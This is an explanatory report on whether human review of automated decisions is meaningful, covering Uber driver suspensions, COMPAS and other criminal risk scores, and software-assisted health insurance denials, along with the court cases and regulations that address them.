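In its draft, the Dutch authority considers human intervention less meaningful if the reviewer only checks a finished output, especially one she cannot explain, because the decision has in essence already been made. It accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can still count if it happens before the final decision. The authority sets no minimum time per file, since a serious decision deserves longer than a trivial one, but it warns that daily quotas can leave reviewers too little time.

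Temporary suspensions are the harder problem for drivers. Software can block an account in a second, and the company can then describe the block as a precaution and the later human decision as the real one. That argument has some merit if the block lasts ten minutes, but much less if it lasts a week, because the driver loses a week's income before anyone considers his case.

The four approaches treat automated suspensions differently. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR allows an automated suspension with a serious enough effect only if an exception applies, and the Dutch authority evidently thought Uber's suspensions met that threshold. British law is more permissive and would usually let software suspend a driver, with a person available afterwards if the driver contests it. California's regulations do not ban software from suspending a worker without human involvement, but they impose duties towards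 the worker, chiefly to give notice and information. The directive is the strictest, because it requires a human to make the decision to suspend.

### How a company could prove it

The 2023 court asked for evidence, and the Dutch guidance is the most useful of the four on this point. It recommends that organisations measure what their reviewers do, as well as keep the written record of human involvement that the EU guidelines already call for. The final version kept this emphasis. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists override rates among the monitoring measures that version recommends.

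The draft treats the override rate as a starting point and proposes a better test, which it calls mystery shopping. The organisation deliberately inserts misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether the reviewers notice. Suppose Uber had planted 20 mistaken suspensions in the Kraków team's files over a month. A reviewer who lifted 18 of them would clearly be reading the files, while one who lifted only 3 would not be, and her overall override rate would then matter little.

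Reviewers could also decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, and the organisation could compare the two to see whether reviewers form their own view. Or it could add people the algorithm did not select to the queue, so that a reviewer can't assume everyone in it is there for a good reason.

Monitoring can defeat its own purpose by making reviewers afraid to disagree with the software. This happened in the Polish offices, which also kept a record of what staff did. The Dutch authority acknowledges this risk and says it depends on how the organisation explains and conducts the monitoring. A sensible precaution would be to ask reviewers for reasons as often when they agree with the software as when they disagree, so that disagreement isn't the only choice that creates work and attracts attention.

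### One suspended driver

Suppose Karim drives for a ride-hailing app in Rotterdam. On a Friday evening, the software blocks his account because three of his trips that week were at least 40% longer than the shortest route. A bridge was closed on two of the trips, and the passenger on the third asked him to stop at a pharmacy. Ewa, a reviewer in another country, opens the file on Monday morning.

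In one version, Ewa's screen shows a red fraud score of 0.91, the three distances and two buttons. She presses "confirm" after forty seconds, and the software permanently closes the driver's account. She may have full authority to reject the accusation, but she has seen nothing that could lead her to do so. Under the Dutch guidance and the Californian definition, the review is weak because she considered no information beyond the output. Under Article 22A, the company could point out that a person pressed the button, but it would struggle to show that her involvement was meaningful.

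In another version, the file opens with a map of each trip, and Ewa can look up road closures. She finds the bridge closure, calls Karim about the third trip and reads the passenger's message in the app. After 15 minutes she reopens the account and writes down why, so the review changes the outcome.

Ewa might also have found that the bridge was open and that no passenger had asked for a stop. If she then closed the account after hearing Karim's explanation, her review would be just as real, even though she reached the same result as the software. A court needs to see what she read and whom she called, because the result would be the same as when she took forty seconds. A company without such records would be in much the same position as Uber in 2023.

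Karim could not work for almost 63 hours over the weekend, and no person took part in the decision to block him. Ewa's handling of the next decision, however careful, does not undo that. In the Dutch authority's view of Uber's suspensions, the Friday block would need its own justification under Article 22. The directive would require someone like Ewa to look at the file before the block took effect.

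Staffing a review team on Friday nights costs money, and a dishonest driver could keep overcharging passengers while his file waits for a reviewer. But the company could withhold the three disputed fares and leave Karim's account open until Monday, which would cost him much less than losing the weekend's work. The case for an immediate block is much stronger when a passenger reports an assault, and calling in a reviewer at night is also easier to justify then.

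## Risk scores in criminal justice: software that may only advise a judge

A human final decision should be most likely to work as a safeguard in a courtroom. A judge sentences defendants in public, after hearing lawyers for both sides. She can ignore the software, and she must give reasons that a higher court can read. Uber, by contrast, lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had done.

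Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The best-known ruling on these scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). All seven justices agreed that a judge may consider a score at sentencing, as long as it does not determine the sentence.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but under the plea agreement the judge could still count them against him at sentencing.

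The judge ordered a background report on Loomis that included an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a violent new crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff decide where to place offenders and how to supervise and treat them. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer has said he did not design it for sentencing. The background report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

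The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision outside.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge reading a COMPAS chart does not know whether it compares the defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

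### Secrecy, groups and gender

On appeal, Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

Loomis's main complaint was that he could not check whether the scores were accurate. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Earlier American rulings had held that a defendant must be able to see and answer the report a judge uses to sentence him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that Loomis had the same copy of the report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check those answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

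Loomis also argued that he was entitled to a sentence based on what he had done, whereas COMPAS describes groups. Thompson compared COMPAS to car insurance, where the insurer knows which groups of drivers are risky but not which driver will crash. Wisconsin's corrections department admits that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never been violent. The justices accepted that a sentence determined by such a score would raise a constitutional problem, but they thought that a score considered alongside other factors gave the judge more information.

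Loomis's remaining objection concerned gender. He believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. They could not settle the point because the method was secret. The court approved the use of gender without finding out how COMPAS used it, holding that it made the scores more accurate either way because men reoffend more often on average. The court also held that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his gender.

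### "Consider" and "rely"

The ruling allows a judge to use a COMPAS score to help divert a low-risk offender from prison, set the conditions of probation, or assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Even when assessing whether supervision is safe, the judge may not treat the score as the determining factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

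Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately because she thought her colleagues had blurred the difference between "considering" a score and "relying" on it. A judge may consider a score, weighing it with everything else, but may not rely on it, which would mean depending on it.

This distinction is hard to follow in practice. If a judge concludes that a man can't be supervised safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison. The score may contribute to that conclusion, yet she may not use it to decide whether he goes to prison. Requiring her to justify the sentence without the score could reconcile these rules, but a high score could then only confirm what she would have done anyway. If it tips a close case towards prison, it has determined the outcome, which the court forbids. The rule makes more sense for a low score that keeps somebody out of prison, which is the first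 use the court lists.

The requirement of independent factors is also weaker than it looks. According to Northpointe's own guide, the risk scores come largely from criminal history. The judge in Loomis's case cited both Loomis's record and his scores, which were partly based on that record. Almost any defendant with a high score will have a past that supports a severe sentence, so a judge who always followed COMPAS could still give respectable reasons for each sentence.

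The EU's Court of Justice avoided this difficulty in the SCHUFA case because it looked at how banks generally responded to low scores. The Wisconsin court, as is normal in an appeal, examined one judge's stated reasons in one case, which could not show whether judges routinely follow the scores.

### What a judge can check

A sentencing judge knows no more about the formula than the defendant does. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the subject, but the court refused it without comment, over her dissent, although the court's opinion cites Northpointe's publications.

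A judge can at least check the facts that go into the score. Suppose the list shows twelve arrests and the defendant proves that one of them was his cousin's. The judge can correct the number, but she can't tell whether the risk score should fall from eight to seven or stay the same unless someone runs the software again. If the defendant instead argues that an arrest at sixteen should hardly matter at thirty-five, she can't tell how much it affected the score.

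Researchers can also test a secret formula without seeing its weights, by comparing people's old scores with what they went on to do. New York did this and judged the general reoffending score satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review for the corrections department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, but a 2010 study concluded that it was reliable. In that study, the general score reached the conventional standard of 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, but the violence score did not. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012 but had not completed a study of its own population by the time of the ruling.

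Good average accuracy can hide errors that affect particular groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It concluded that the software was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white defendants, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Whichever side was right, a judge reviewing a single file could not have seen such a pattern.

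Abrahamson also cited a study that makes the secrecy look unnecessary. In it, a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. All four would normally be in the judge's papers. If that result holds generally, a court could use a published formula and lose little accuracy, and the defendant in the example could work out how his cousin's arrest had affected his score.

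In Europe, the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling offers a compromise by letting a court or data protection authority examine the trade secret on behalf of the person affected, but nobody did this for Loomis.

### Whether a warning helps

The court's main remedy was a written warning. Any background report that includes a COMPAS assessment must set out the limits on its use and tell the judge that:

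- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups and cannot identify a high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- Wisconsin has not tested the tool on its own population, and such tools need regular monitoring and adjustment
- the developer intended it for corrections staff and not for sentencing

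Loomis's own case gives some reason to doubt that the new cautions change much. They did not yet exist when he was sentenced, but his report already stated that risk scores should not determine whether an offender goes to prison. The judge knew this and still mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. The court upheld the sentence because the judge said the scores had made no difference, and it concluded that he had given them "little or no weight". The earlier warning may be why he gave them so little weight, but one case isn't enough to tell.

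The warning's vague wording is a bigger problem. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about race still doesn't know whether to treat a black defendant's score of eight as a seven, ignore it or use it as it stands. It would help her more to know that, say, 55 of every 100 people in Wisconsin with that score were arrested again within two years, because she would then see that many people labeled "high risk" were not.

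Abrahamson wanted to go further and require judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. This would give an appeal court something to examine, but courts could easily comply by pasting a standard paragraph into every file.

The court's decision ultimately depended on the judge's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He was presumably sincere, but he had seen the scores before sentencing, and nobody can reliably disregard what they already know. There is no way to tell whether the scores changed the sentence in a single case, but researchers can measure their effect across many cases by showing judges the score in some and withholding it in others.

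### The Dane County trial

Greiner, Imai and colleagues ran such an experiment in Dane County, also in Wisconsin, on a different tool used at an earlier stage of the process. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates whether someone who has just been arrested will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and it comes with a recommendation to the judge.

At the first hearing, the judge chooses between a "signature bond", which lets the person go without a deposit, and cash bail. She can add conditions such as drug testing or an order to stay away from someone. Some people given cash bail can pay it and avoid jail.

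The researchers randomly assigned whether the judge received the PSA in each case. The two sets of cases should therefore have been alike in other respects, so the researchers could attribute a difference in her decisions to the assessment without having to ask her what she would have decided otherwise.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported early results, now dated, from preliminary data. Providing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but it may have made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter with men whom it rated as risky. It seemed to widen an existing gap between the sexes and made no substantial difference to racial gaps.

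The same analysis suggested that the PSA's recommendations might be too severe, unless a county considers missed hearings and new crimes very harmful. If they are too severe, a judge who often rejected advice to require cash bail would have been right to do so.

A tool can also change decisions without improving them. Improvement is hard to measure because when a judge demands cash and the person stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have turned up in court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the trial's random assignment to compare the judge's errors with and without the PSA despite these unknown outcomes. It found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following the PSA automatically would generally have done worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

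This is good news for human judgment and rather bad news for the tool, but it comes from one county and one instrument.

### Virginia's young defendants

Virginia gave its judges risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, which also predates 2025. They used court records instead of an experiment, so their conclusions depend on how well they separated the effect of the scores from the effects of other changes in the courts.

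Researchers found that risk scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age was part of the explanation. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often. Judges still regularly treated them leniently, because the law has long regarded a nineteen-year-old as less to blame than a forty-year-old who does the same thing. The judges were pursuing an aim of sentencing that the tool didn't address. COMPAS doesn't address it either, as the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted. Someone who measures only predictions will count this leniency as a mistake.

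More recent research has not overturned this conclusion. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the literature on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that software has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in knowledge of how judges respond to advice and how that response varies between judges and settings. The evidence suggests that risk scores often have little influence, although courts have spent years arguing over how much influence to allow them.

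### Why the override rate proves so little

Police in Spain, by contrast, have kept most of the ratings their risk tool produces. The Interior Ministry's VioGén system rates the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a questionnaire about the case, and the software converts the answers into a risk level that guides how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level if they think the woman is in more danger.

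The Spanish police officer who may change the rating is often the one who supplied the answers, so some of his judgment enters before the software produces anything. If a woman's account alarms him, he may already have recorded the threats as severe. His agreement with the result may then mean only that it reflects his own opinion, but it could equally mean that he stopped thinking once a level appeared on the screen. The rates alone therefore can't show that American judges think for themselves and Spanish officers do not.

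To tell these apart, somebody would have to read the files. The most useful would be those where a woman with a low rating later came to harm. If her statement mentioned a gun that the questionnaire had no box for, and the officer left the rating unchanged, he failed at the task he was there to do.

A high override rate isn't reassuring either. Suppose two judges each reject the recommendation in 30 of 100 bail cases. One does so because of facts she learns at the hearings, such as that a man has moved in with his sister and started a job. The other does so out of leniency toward women, a possible pattern in the preliminary Dane County results. The second judge has added a bias that the software didn't have, yet both have the same override rate.

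Wisconsin's corrections department predicts that staff will disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances that the tool does not take into account. This is a sensible rough check, and a supervisor has good reason to talk to an officer who has never disagreed in five years. But an officer who disagrees in 10% of cases may still be overriding the tool in the wrong ones.

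Judges also learn about some of their mistakes but not others. If a judge rejects a high score and releases a man who then attacks someone, she will hear about it. But when she rejects a low score and jails a man, nobody can find out whether he would have caused trouble. She therefore has a reason to override the software mainly to be harsher, whatever the merits of the cases.

### India's draft rules

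The Indian judiciary has proposed to do without risk scores altogether. In June 2026 it published the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) as a draft for public comment. They are not yet law, and Chief Justice Surya Kant still called them draft regulations in a speech on 1 October, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* explains that even a final version would take effect in each court only on a date set by the relevant chief justice.

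The draft prohibits AI risk scoring "for any purpose in Court processes". The ban expressly covers flight risk, the risk of reoffending, eligibility for bail, and the credibility of parties and witnesses. Another clause forbids any use of AI to predict how an accused person or witness will behave. No authority may relax these prohibitions. COMPAS and the PSA would presumably be unlawful in an Indian court, even if they came with written warnings and the judge were free to disregard their scores.

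The draft is less strict about other advice on sentencing, which an AI system may give if a human reviews it and the judge evaluates the matter independently. Software might be allowed to summarise the sentences that courts have given in similar cases, but not to estimate whether the defendant will offend again. The draft also bars opaque systems from any process that may materially affect a person's rights or liberty, so a secret formula like Northpointe's would be barred on that ground too.

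The permitted uses are mostly clerical. With written approval, courts may use AI to schedule hearings, find defects in new filings, search for precedents, summarise documents, translate judgments and transcribe proceedings. The drafters also included a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and a court that refuses a tool must record its reasons.

A designated officer must certify that an automated transcript is accurate, and a human must verify each translation against the original. Lawyers and litigants who use AI to prepare a filing would have to disclose it in a prescribed declaration or certificate, according to Financial Express' *Supreme Court’s AI framework explained*. Anyone who makes a decision with the help of AI, including a judge, is solely accountable for it and can't plead that the system was opaque or had invented a precedent.

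The duty to check AI output has a gap. Officers must take reasonable care to verify the output before they use it, but the person responsible for the tool may waive verification by recording the reasons in writing. The draft does not list which reasons are acceptable, so a court with a long backlog might often cite a shortage of time.

Under the ban on risk scores, an Indian judge who hears a bail application must still estimate whether the accused will come back for trial, using the file, the arguments and her own experience. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin defended risk tools partly because so many decisions in criminal justice otherwise depend on a judge's intuition. A defendant can't inspect a judge's intuition either, and no state has run a validation study on it. But he can try to persuade the judge directly, and she has to give him reasons about his own case.

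## Health insurance denials: a doctor's signature under time limits and targets

When patients complain that software cut off their nursing-home care, American health insurers point to the signature of the doctor who reviewed the stay. But that doctor works from a file, for a company that gains when the stay ends, whereas a judge who sees a risk score hears both sides in public and saves no money by being severe.

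The best-documented dispute concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Insurers use it in Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. The private plans must cover the same services but may check whether a patient still needs them.

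### Frances Walter's 17th day

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone in a Wisconsin apartment, was in a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, reconstructed her case in a 2023 series reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired a company called naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. NaviHealth's program, nH Predict, uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar patients in a database of 6 million. It then produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. For Walter, the estimate was 16.6 days.

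naviHealth repeatedly cited that number in its assessments of whether Walter met the coverage requirements. Two days before the denial, one of the company's medical directors cited it again while asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Security Health Plan stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes from June 2019, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help.

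Walter contested the denial. More than a year later, a federal judge called it "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money.

The people who looked after Walter recorded what she could and couldn't do, and the program supplied an average based on the length of other people's stays. The medical director then had to apply Medicare's legal test and should have made an independent judgment in doing so. As UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains, Medicare covers a nursing-home stay if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only there. The length of other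 people's stays doesn't show whether Walter, who had one usable arm and nobody at home, met that test.

Citing the estimate suggests that the director treated a forecast as evidence of recovery, though it does not prove that the director ignored the notes. Only an examination of Walter's condition could show whether the forecast had come true. Security Health Plan could have questioned the conclusion before it stopped paying, but adopted it instead. The judge compared the claim of recovery with the evidence only after Walter had paid for the care herself.

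### What the estimate measures

Even an accurate average is a poor cutoff. If people like Walter stay an average of 16.6 days, many of them need longer, and those who do are the sickest.

The estimate may not measure recovery well either. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out to STAT that people also leave nursing homes because they run out of money or have poor insurance. A database of past stays includes these departures alongside real recoveries. If insurers ended coverage for earlier patients too soon, the program may predict too little time for similar patients. naviHealth has not published any study of how well the predictions work in practice.

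Several former naviHealth employees still found the program helpful for understanding what a patient would probably need, but they objected to how managers used it.

### A target for the people who can say yes

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in May 2020, about a year after Walter's denial. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth's goal for case managers in 2022 was to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the program projected. For 2023, the company narrowed the margin to less than 1%.

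naviHealth measured the target across all of a case manager's patients. Ten patients with 100 projected days between them could therefore stay 101 days in total. Suppose one of the ten catches pneumonia and needs ten extra days. The case manager must then find nine days among the other nine patients, or miss the target. Under the 3% target she would have had to find seven.

The two figures may not be quite comparable. The 2023 figure included short stays, such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital, but the 2022 document did not mention them. Short stays lower the total, so the tightening may have been milder than it looks.

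The case managers, whom UnitedHealth calls care coordinators, assemble the records, run the program and decide whether to press for more time. UnitedHealth Group told the court that they may approve care but that only a medical director, who is a licensed physician, may deny it. The target puts pressure on case managers not to approve care, which weakens the protection that this rule seems to give patients. A case manager's figures get worse if she approves five more days and improve if a doctor denies them.

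It also makes her ask how to get a patient out by the projected date instead of whether he is ready to leave. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked for naviHealth, recalled a 78-year-old knee patient who could not manage the stairs in his home when his date arrived. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had trained him to go up and down on his bottom. Lynch conceded that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him. She later lost her job, which she said was because she had missed paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this one.

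UnitedHealth disputes that the target worked this way. It says the 1% figure was one of several measures, that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care, and that supervisors only looked into the reasons when it was missed. The former case managers told STAT that supervisors cared intensely about the figure and that case managers who missed it could be disciplined.

The target in the documents applied to case managers, not to the doctors who sign denials. The doctors seem to have struggled with the number of files. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. The case managers had clearly marked these patients as not ready to leave. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and that poor decisions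 were inevitable with so many complicated cases. naviHealth said that it was not aware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read the whole file.

According to UnitedHealth's staffing figures, naviHealth had about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors in 2026. One case manager interviewed by STAT in 2023 had 27 patients. If that caseload were typical, there would be about 330 patients for every director. Most of those cases may never reach a doctor, but the directors also review other requests, such as those for admission.

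### The tool as a guide

naviHealth's answer has stayed the same since 2023. A spokesperson told CBS News, for *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and is "a guide" to the care a patient may need. UnitedHealth adds that its medical directors make every adverse decision, and that they base it on Medicare's criteria.

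This could be true and the program could still have a great deal of influence, because a doctor can sign every denial while the projected date determines when the file comes up for review. According to STAT, naviHealth told its case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly that date. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to go home, one training document instructed case managers to point out that the projection came from similar patients and ask why this one would be any different. The nursing home then has to show why the patient is different, although Medicare's test is based on the individual patient. naviHealth said the document was only meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

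There are good reasons to question long nursing home stays. Nursing homes used to profit from keeping patients as long as possible, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. In 2022 Optum, the UnitedHealth division that ran naviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care, but cutting days that patients needed would have saved money just as cutting unnecessary days would.

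Patients can appeal to an outside contractor, but a new denial can follow a successful appeal. Gloria Bent's husband Gary was recovering from brain surgery when naviHealth tried to end his stay. She won two appeals, but naviHealth issued a third denial a few days later, and she lost that appeal. Gary went home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from bacterial meningitis. A former case manager said her supervisor had told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. naviHealth said a repeated denial can be justified, for example if a wheelchair ramp has since been installed at the patient's home.

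### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle in a fall at 91. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reports his family's account that the insurer declared him safe to go home while his physical therapist was still recording paralysed and weak muscles, and that he paid about $150,000 to stay in care for another year, until his death. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the AI's predictions.

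These are allegations. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anybody's coverage.

The most widely quoted allegation is that the program has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

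The newsletter also cites federal figures on denied nursing-home stays. Patients who appealed succeeded about 95% of the time, and 97% of the time when naviHealth had handled the request. The first figure probably includes naviHealth's cases, so the gap between those cases and the rest may be somewhat larger. Still, the high overall rate suggests that insurers were refusing stays they could not defend, with or without this program.

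In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the state-law claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) reports that he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. He also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process. The case now depends on a promise in UnitedHealth's plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, which the plaintiffs say the software made instead.

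The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also show how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors, and what its internal AI Review Board wrote about the program. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The plaintiffs can probably manage without them, because a program with ordinary code can still determine a decision if managers penalise people for departing from its output.

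The order cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company took on naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so the increase doesn't show which of them caused it. STAT later found written naviHealth rules that didn't depend on predicted stays. Until November 2023, for instance, most requests from permanent nursing home residents had to go straight to a doctor, who usually refused them, according to two employees.

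Causation will also affect who can join the lawsuit. The proposed class is members who "had benefits denied due to Defendants' use of nH Predict". UnitedHealth can argue that this requires a separate inquiry into each patient, since a doctor might have refused some of them anyway. The plaintiffs' way of calculating the harm partly answers this objection. Their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid premiums for a review process they did not get. On that theory, UnitedHealth could have broken its promise even to patients whose benefits a careful doctor would have denied.

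In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The main complaint about another insurer, Cigna, is how quickly its doctors rejected claims. ProPublica reported in 2023 that they had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review, which would have been enough for 1,200 claims at five minutes each.

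Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which the company accepts the test or treatment. If it is not, the claim goes to a doctor, who can reject many such claims in one batch. As ProPublica describes it, PxDx is simple rule matching that makes no prediction about the patient and was not trained on data, although CBS News describes the process as using artificial intelligence.

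Cigna defended PxDx as a sorting tool that doesn't use AI and speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive services. It also said that nobody goes without care because of the review, since it takes place after treatment. Patients may still have to pay for the service if the claim is denied.

Cigna's defence is somewhat persuasive where a rule has no exceptions, because a doctor who read those files would change no decisions. But the doctor's signature is then also unnecessary, and the insurer could publish the rule instead. If the rule has exceptions, someone has to open the file to find them. An average review time of 1.2 seconds is easier to interpret than an override rate, because no doctor can read a medical record in that time.

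Cigna members sued in California. On 30 October 2026, they asked the court to certify a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

### Who signs, what they examine and how they are paid

American lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a doctor's involvement in denials. A federal rule for Medicare Advantage has applied since January 2024, and California's SB 1120 followed in 2025 and Arizona's HB 2175 in July 2026. Meanwhile, the federal government is testing software-assisted review itself. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) started in January 2026 and brings advance approval of selected treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators, to traditional Medicare in six states.

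| Rule | Who must sign a denial | What they must examine | Pay and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise | The circumstances of the individual patient | Not covered |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | The patient's own history and condition; the software may not rely solely on group data | Not covered |
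| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Each case individually, with independent medical judgment | Not covered |
| WISeR pilot | A licensed clinician | Medicare's existing coverage criteria | Pays the reviewing companies a share of the savings |

Walter's denial would have satisfied a rule that required only a doctor's signature, since a medical director took part. The federal rule also requires a clinician to reassess the patient before care ends. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that a plan may use software to predict a length of stay, but cannot end care on the basis of "that prediction alone". The word "alone" could still allow a denial in which a director cites the estimate and adds a sentence about good progress.

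The requirement for individual review is also much older than the software. In the 1987 case *Fox v. Bowen*, a judge held that nursing-home patients are entitled to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, which blanket rules may not replace. Walter's payments stopped 32 years later, so a lack of rules about what to examine cannot explain what happened to her.

California's law covers any algorithm or software tool, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that a system like PxDx isn't AI. The law's restriction on group data seems aimed at programs like nH Predict, though naviHealth could reply that it enters each patient's own details before comparing them with group data. The law probably wouldn't have helped Walter, because the Medicare Act overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, a problem the *Lokken* plaintiffs also faced.

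Arizona's law comes closest to addressing the problem at Cigna. It bars medical directors from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a case manager or a program. It is hard to see how a doctor could exercise independent judgment on a batch of claims at 1.2 seconds each. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would have to argue from the insurer's records that the doctor did not exercise independent judgment.

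Of the four, only WISeR deals with money, and its approach is worrying because the companies that review requests earn more when Medicare spends less. Medicare adjusts their payments for the quality of their work, and a clinician must approve each refusal. But a clinician also approved each refusal at naviHealth, where the trouble started with what the company rewarded.

Insurers already have the figures that would show whether a review is real. Cigna's records showed the seconds spent per claim, and naviHealth tracked its case managers' performance against the 1% target monthly. A state could require insurers to report review time per claim, performance against such targets, and the number of patients per doctor. It could also forbid any target that counts a patient's extra days against the person who approves them.

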